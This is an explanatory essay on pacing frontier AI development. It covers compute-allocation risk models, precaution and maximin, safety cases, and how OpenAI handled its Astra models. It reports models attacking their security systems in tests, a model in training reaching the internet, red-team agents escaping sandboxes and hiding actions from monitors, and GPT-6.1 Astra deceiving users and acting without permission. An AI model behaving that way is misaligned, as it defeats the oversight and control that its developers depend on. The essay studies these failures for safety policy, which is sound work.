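Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, links the rate of safety progress to how a developer uses its computing power. The developer divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Better models speed up capability research, while safety research builds knowledge that protects every later model. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard (the chance that it happens now, if it hasn't already) is:

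hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step of progress × speed) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 after a year, a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A slowdown without safety research can increase the total risk, because the developer still takes all the same steps, each as dangerous as before, and dangerous models run for longer.

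Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In his model, developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. He calculates that a month of safety research, using the usual 5% of compute, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That is equivalent to a *k* of about 100% a year in the earlier illustration.

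Gan inferred this figure from the AI Futures Project's estimate that outside assessors and government risk caps would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those measures as a 12-month pause and works out how productive the research must have been to account for that drop.

He then compares six rules. Five delay some stage of progress by up to a year, while the sixth, the safety floor, causes no delay.

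| Rule | What the developer must do | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continue at full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and use its compute for safety | 20% | 54% |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | 46% | 68% |
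| Pause without safety research | Use all compute to serve customers | 63% | 69% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Slow down whenever the hazard reaches the cap | 65% | More than 99% |
| Research lag | Use only older models for capability research | 68% | 87% |

In this scenario, how the developer uses its compute matters more than whether it pauses. Moving some compute to safety research without any delay reduces the risk more than pausing for a year and using the compute to serve customers. In the last column, Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75%, so that column shows what each rule achieves with weaker research.

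The research lag resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposes, and it has the least effect in the main scenario. The lag differs in that it reaches 21 months and moves no compute to safety, while Amodei's wait is much shorter and would probably exempt safety work. The result still suggests that a waiting period gives little protection unless the company uses the time for safety.

The ceiling's poor result is more surprising, because its purpose is to limit danger. Gan sets it at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project suggests. But monthly risks accumulate, and a developer that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. If safety research is weak, staying under the cap also forces the developer to go so slowly that it spends years just below it. A limit on the total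 risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

A developer could comply with the ceiling much more safely by doing the safety research first. In Gan's scenario, it spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, capability research would need only an eighth of the developer's compute after the delay instead of half, and safety research could use the rest. Gan estimates that this plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, or 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as he assumes.

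He uses the plan to examine whether a government could promise both a cap on hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Before any safety work, the final model's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, but the developer also has to build the model in that time. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule could keep both promises. The plan works above 69%, and he doesn't know whether both promises can be kept between those figures.

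The safest version would be a heavy loss for customers, who would get no service for 30 months. Over five years the loss would be smaller, at 13% of the value of the service, because AI is much more useful in the later years. If the government could be confident in the assumed productivity, 7.5 months of initial safety work would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% over five years, though about half over the first two, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

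The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If they do, pausing at the start reduces the risk most, from 75% to 15%. If half of those lessons become useless along the way and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

Gan assumes that developers obey the rules, that compute keeps growing during a pause, and that the danger ends when the strongest model is finished. He also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard, although current tests are far from able to do so. He counts what customers lose but not the lives that earlier AI might save, and he gives no separate value to future generations, so his model can't show how much delay is worthwhile. The results don't depend on the risk being 75%. If it were 5%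 and the ceiling fell in proportion, safety research would need to be just as productive to keep both promises.

### Choosing when nobody knows the probabilities

Governments must decide without knowing *p*, *k* or *c*. In a cost-benefit analysis, they would use their best estimates and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose *p* is 10%, *c* is 1%, and nobody knows whether *k* is 35% or 5%. Waiting four years raises the expected value from 90% to 93.7% if *k* is 35%, and lowers it to 88.2% if *k* is 5%. The delay is worthwhile if there is at least a one in three chance that *k* is 35%.

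This method makes people state their assumptions, and it can give a useful answer even when the estimates are rough. But the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened may be little more than a guess, so someone who favours a particular policy can usually find numbers that support it.

The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. In the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Most supporters of safety testing could accept that. Stronger forms, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, require people to show that a potentially dangerous activity is safe before they do it.

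The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing prevents harm from bad medicines, but people may die while they wait for good ones. If regulators must avoid any serious risk, they can neither approve a drug quickly nor delay it. Likewise, building superintelligence might kill everyone, while refusing to build it might let people die of curable diseases or leave the world less able to stop a pandemic. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

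Defenders can reply by limiting the principle to irreversible catastrophes such as extinction. Most harms of delay, though terrible for the people who suffer them, would leave a society that could still build the technology later. Sunstein has supported a narrower principle of this kind for catastrophic risks. It avoids his objection when only one of the options could lead to such a catastrophe. If a halt also carried a serious risk of one, for example because enforcing it required a permanent tyranny, people would have to compare probabilities again.

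A stricter rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that this is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results.

Supporters of a halt can make a good case for the first and third conditions. They differ most from Bostrom and Amodei on the second. Harari, who considers superintelligence unnecessary, would lose little by giving it up, but a person with a fatal disease might lose their life. The rule therefore can't settle the matter for people who disagree about the benefits.

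Maximin is also a poor argument for slowing down. Building a system could end in extinction whether it happens now or in four years, so both options have the same worst outcome, even if the delay makes that outcome much less likely. Taken literally, the rule supports only a permanent ban, and it doesn't clearly support even that if something other than AI could also destroy humanity.

In a more practical version, Gan asks whether a rule's guarantees would hold at every level of research productivity that the government cannot rule out. This protects against the worst credible case rather than the worst imaginable one, and better evidence can narrow the range of levels to consider. If the government could not rule out any level, it could not guarantee both a strict limit on danger and a short delay.

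## How risk assessment and mitigation are combined in practice

Developers have to decide what to do with particular models while people still disagree about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. Most frontier companies use some version of the same procedure. They assess what a model could do, match the safeguards to its abilities, and hold the model back if the safeguards fall short.

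### The procedure step by step

A complete version has seven steps. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone carry out a biological attack.

1. The developer, or a regulator, sets a tolerable level of risk before anyone knows how the model will perform. Here the limit is a one in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that would not have happened without the model.
2. Staff identify the hazards and the path by which each could lead to harm. An attacker would have to gain access to the model, get past its safeguards and then succeed with its help.
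3. Researchers forecast the model's capabilities before training, for instance from smaller runs, and measure them while training continues.
4. The developer ties each capability threshold to the safeguards it requires. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, the developer must have filters that withstand expert attack.
5. Staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It includes an estimate of the residual risk, which remains after the safeguards are in place.
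6. Reviewers decide separately whether the developer may continue training, use the model internally and release it. If the safety case for one of these activities fails, that activity stops.
7. Staff monitor the model and reopen the decision when they learn of a new ability, an incident or a flaw in a safeguard.

A developer might estimate the residual risk by assuming that 20 groups a year would seriously try to misuse its model, that 5% of them would get past the safeguards, and that 1% of those would carry out an attack they could not have managed otherwise. The risk is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01, or about 1% a year, which is ten times the 0.1% limit. The developer could try to cut the share that gets past the safeguards to 0.5%, or offer the model only to vetted customers so that no more than two of the groups could get it.

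If a developer can't show that either measure works, it doesn't release the model. It might still use the model internally, where outside attackers have no access, but that would need a separate safety case covering theft and anything the model might do unprompted.

Nobody knows the real numbers this precisely. If the 1% could plausibly be 10%, the risk could be 10% a year, so the procedure also has to specify whether the limit applies to the developer's best estimate or to a pessimistic one.

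The procedure begins as a safety requirement, since none of its steps directly limits capability. It becomes a restriction on development if the safety case for training fails, because the developer must stop training, however valuable the model might have been. Training also stops if the evidence is inconclusive, because stopping is the default. Unlike a compute cap, the restriction lasts only until the developer has a better safety case.

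### From if-then commitments to safety cases

The usual name for this approach, "if-then commitments", comes from Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model acquires a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when the ability will arrive, or whether it ever will.

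Companies had begun writing rules of this kind the year before. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises OpenAI's first version. The company would test for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts gains from better algorithms. A model trained with 16 times the effective compute of the last one would go through at least four tests. A model could cross a threshold between tests, so a developer has to set the threshold some way below the level it considers dangerous.

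In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three contained conditions for halting both development and deployment.

The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks associated with a model of "High" capability before deploying it. For a model with "Critical" capability, the company must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

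An if-then rule specifies which safeguards a developer needs, and a safety case is meant to show that those safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to other safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

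A safety case usually divides one large claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, no model has attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For instance, if monitors could not detect the reasoning, the absence of any recorded attempt would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

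*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the method to training itself. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, it argues, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

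OpenAI's guidelines for AI training give several people the power to stop a training run. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The project's head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each has a veto. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Staff who discover a flaw that could invalidate the case must start the procedure for pausing every affected run.

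The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees need a model that can reach real systems, so when they start using it, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

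### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to restricted release

OpenAI had to use much of this procedure in August 2026, before it had published the guidelines. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

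OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to better-isolated computers. Safety and alignment work moved first. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this typically required about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

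OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two paths to severe harm: criminals might use the model, or the model might attack systems without permission. An attack by the model can happen inside the company, so restricting customers would not have been enough.

To measure the danger, OpenAI first gave Astra a benchmark of known software flaws, on which it scored 100%. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the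 first of its models to do so.

The evidence about safeguards was more mixed. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. The refusal rate therefore can't by itself establish that the residual risk is low. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI has further protections, including automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

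OpenAI based a test for unauthorised actions on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on a known problem, though Astra might have recognised that it was being tested, and it might fail in a different way next time.

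OpenAI then made separate decisions about training, internal use and release. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. In early September it released Astra but gave only a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards for everyone else might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

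A company can restrict development on the basis of doubt, without waiting for an attack. But Astra's safeguards only had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that standard and judged for itself whether Astra met it. Outsiders could not check that judgment because the standard has no numerical threshold.

### The companies' record of stopping

OpenAI stopped or delayed some of its work at least five times in 2026.

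| What stopped | Why | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model, before 20 July | The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed | New tests, monitoring and user controls; OpenAI restored limited access |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
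| OpenAI's largest planned training run, until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical capability | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs, after agents had tested the defences |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | The model deceived users and exceeded its authority | Nothing: OpenAI still listed it as held back in mid-November |

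The first stop shows why deploying a model internally needs a separate decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the failures appeared only when staff used the model for long tasks. The summer stops were partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

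OpenAI's September pause has ended. It began after a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access, 23 days after the company had restarted its large run under stricter requirements. Those requirements were evidently not strict enough, but OpenAI responded much faster than in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a control that it says can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

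During an 11-day pause in frontier model training over security concerns, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their sandboxes. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave the sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, and it resumed training after making repairs.

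The flaws are good evidence that the pause was useful, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI ended it at the right time. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

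The decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct, not a new capability threshold. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Developers therefore can't use good results for one model as the safety case for the next, even when the two are closely related.

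It is also a fairly easy case. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI gave up one release and hoped to train later models from the same base. A harder test would be a model that customers want and that behaves well, but whose safety case fails because of a danger nobody can see.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's 2023 pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. The new version replaced the pledge with public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

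This may be right about a single company, and the same collective problem leads others to call for legislation. But it means that a failed safety requirement no longer stops development in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. Anthropic still chose to delay pretraining by at least six weeks in November, which shows that it can wait without a pledge. Outsiders can rely less on such a choice than on a rule, because the company could choose differently next time.

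### Weak points and proposed repairs

Companies still assess themselves. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to the company's leaders, who receive recommendations from an internal advisory group. The vetoes in the September guidelines also belong to a company's senior staff, and the company loses money when they use them. Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

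Outside assessors can help if they have enough access and can publish what they find. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, though with less access than Altman had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it can publish the finding only if OpenAI formally attests to it, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide unfavourable findings, but only a regulator with the power to suspend a model, not an assessor, could stop it against the company's wishes.

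Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even outside review would be enough. He argues that if a company only has to convince auditors before it deploys a model, the check could come too late. Thieves could also steal the company's research methods even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Reviewing each training run and requiring strong security would partly answer these objections.

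Westover's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve, so companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If he is right, the outcome would depend more on how strict the reviewers were than on the arguments they reviewed.

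A company can also change its thresholds. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework sets thresholds for. Some revisions are sensible, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but revising a threshold just before a model would cross it defeats its purpose. A law could require companies to set their thresholds before training begins and to get a regulator's consent before weakening them during training.

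A company may also cite a rival's release as a reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI writes in its framework, as quoted by AINews, that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, with each company's safeguards only slightly stronger than a competitor's.

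Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also working on best practice because risks now arise during development, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements. Voluntary standards would show outsiders which companies fall short, but a company under competitive pressure could still stop following them.

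### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep human error from causing a disaster. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks new rules will not be enough without a change of culture. Regulators in both industries also state tolerable risk as a number, which AI companies rarely do.

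For large airliners, engineers must expect any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened roughly once every million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours, were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million allowance among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

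No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This calculation does not hold if one event can disable all three. In 1989, debris from an exploding engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10, and 112 people died.

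American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of no more than one core-damaging accident per reactor in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors at that limit would have about one such accident a century. They also set a goal based on risks people already accept. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident, which is an added risk of about one in two million a year.

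A similar goal for AI would be far stricter than current proposals. The AI Futures Project suggests a risk ceiling of about 1% a month for each developer, which over a year adds up to more than 200,000 times the nuclear goal. That ceiling also applies to a disaster that could kill everyone, while the nuclear goal concerns the risk to people near a plant. Competition may explain some of the gap, since a nuclear regulator that refuses a licence needn't worry that a less careful company will build the same reactor first.

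AI regulators could copy the practice of setting a limit in advance, but they could not copy most of the calculation behind it. Engineers know how often a valve or pump fails because thousands of similar ones have been used for years. A new frontier model has no such record, and its successor may behave differently. Its safeguards may also fail together, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

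Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by defining a system's boundary and the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider its intended use more than deliberate attacks. A general-purpose model has no comparably narrow set of operating conditions, and misuse is one of the main dangers.

Aviation regulators face a related problem with ordinary software, which fails because of design errors rather than wear. They generally don't accept a failure probability for software. Instead, they require more rigorous development and independent checking when a fault would be more dangerous.

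AI regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring strict development practices where nobody can estimate the probability of harm and setting numerical limits on what testers can measure, such as the share of planted misconduct that monitors miss or the time staff take to stop a run. A developer could meet every limit and still build a catastrophic model, but it would have to stop if it exceeded one, even if its executives considered the safeguards sufficient.
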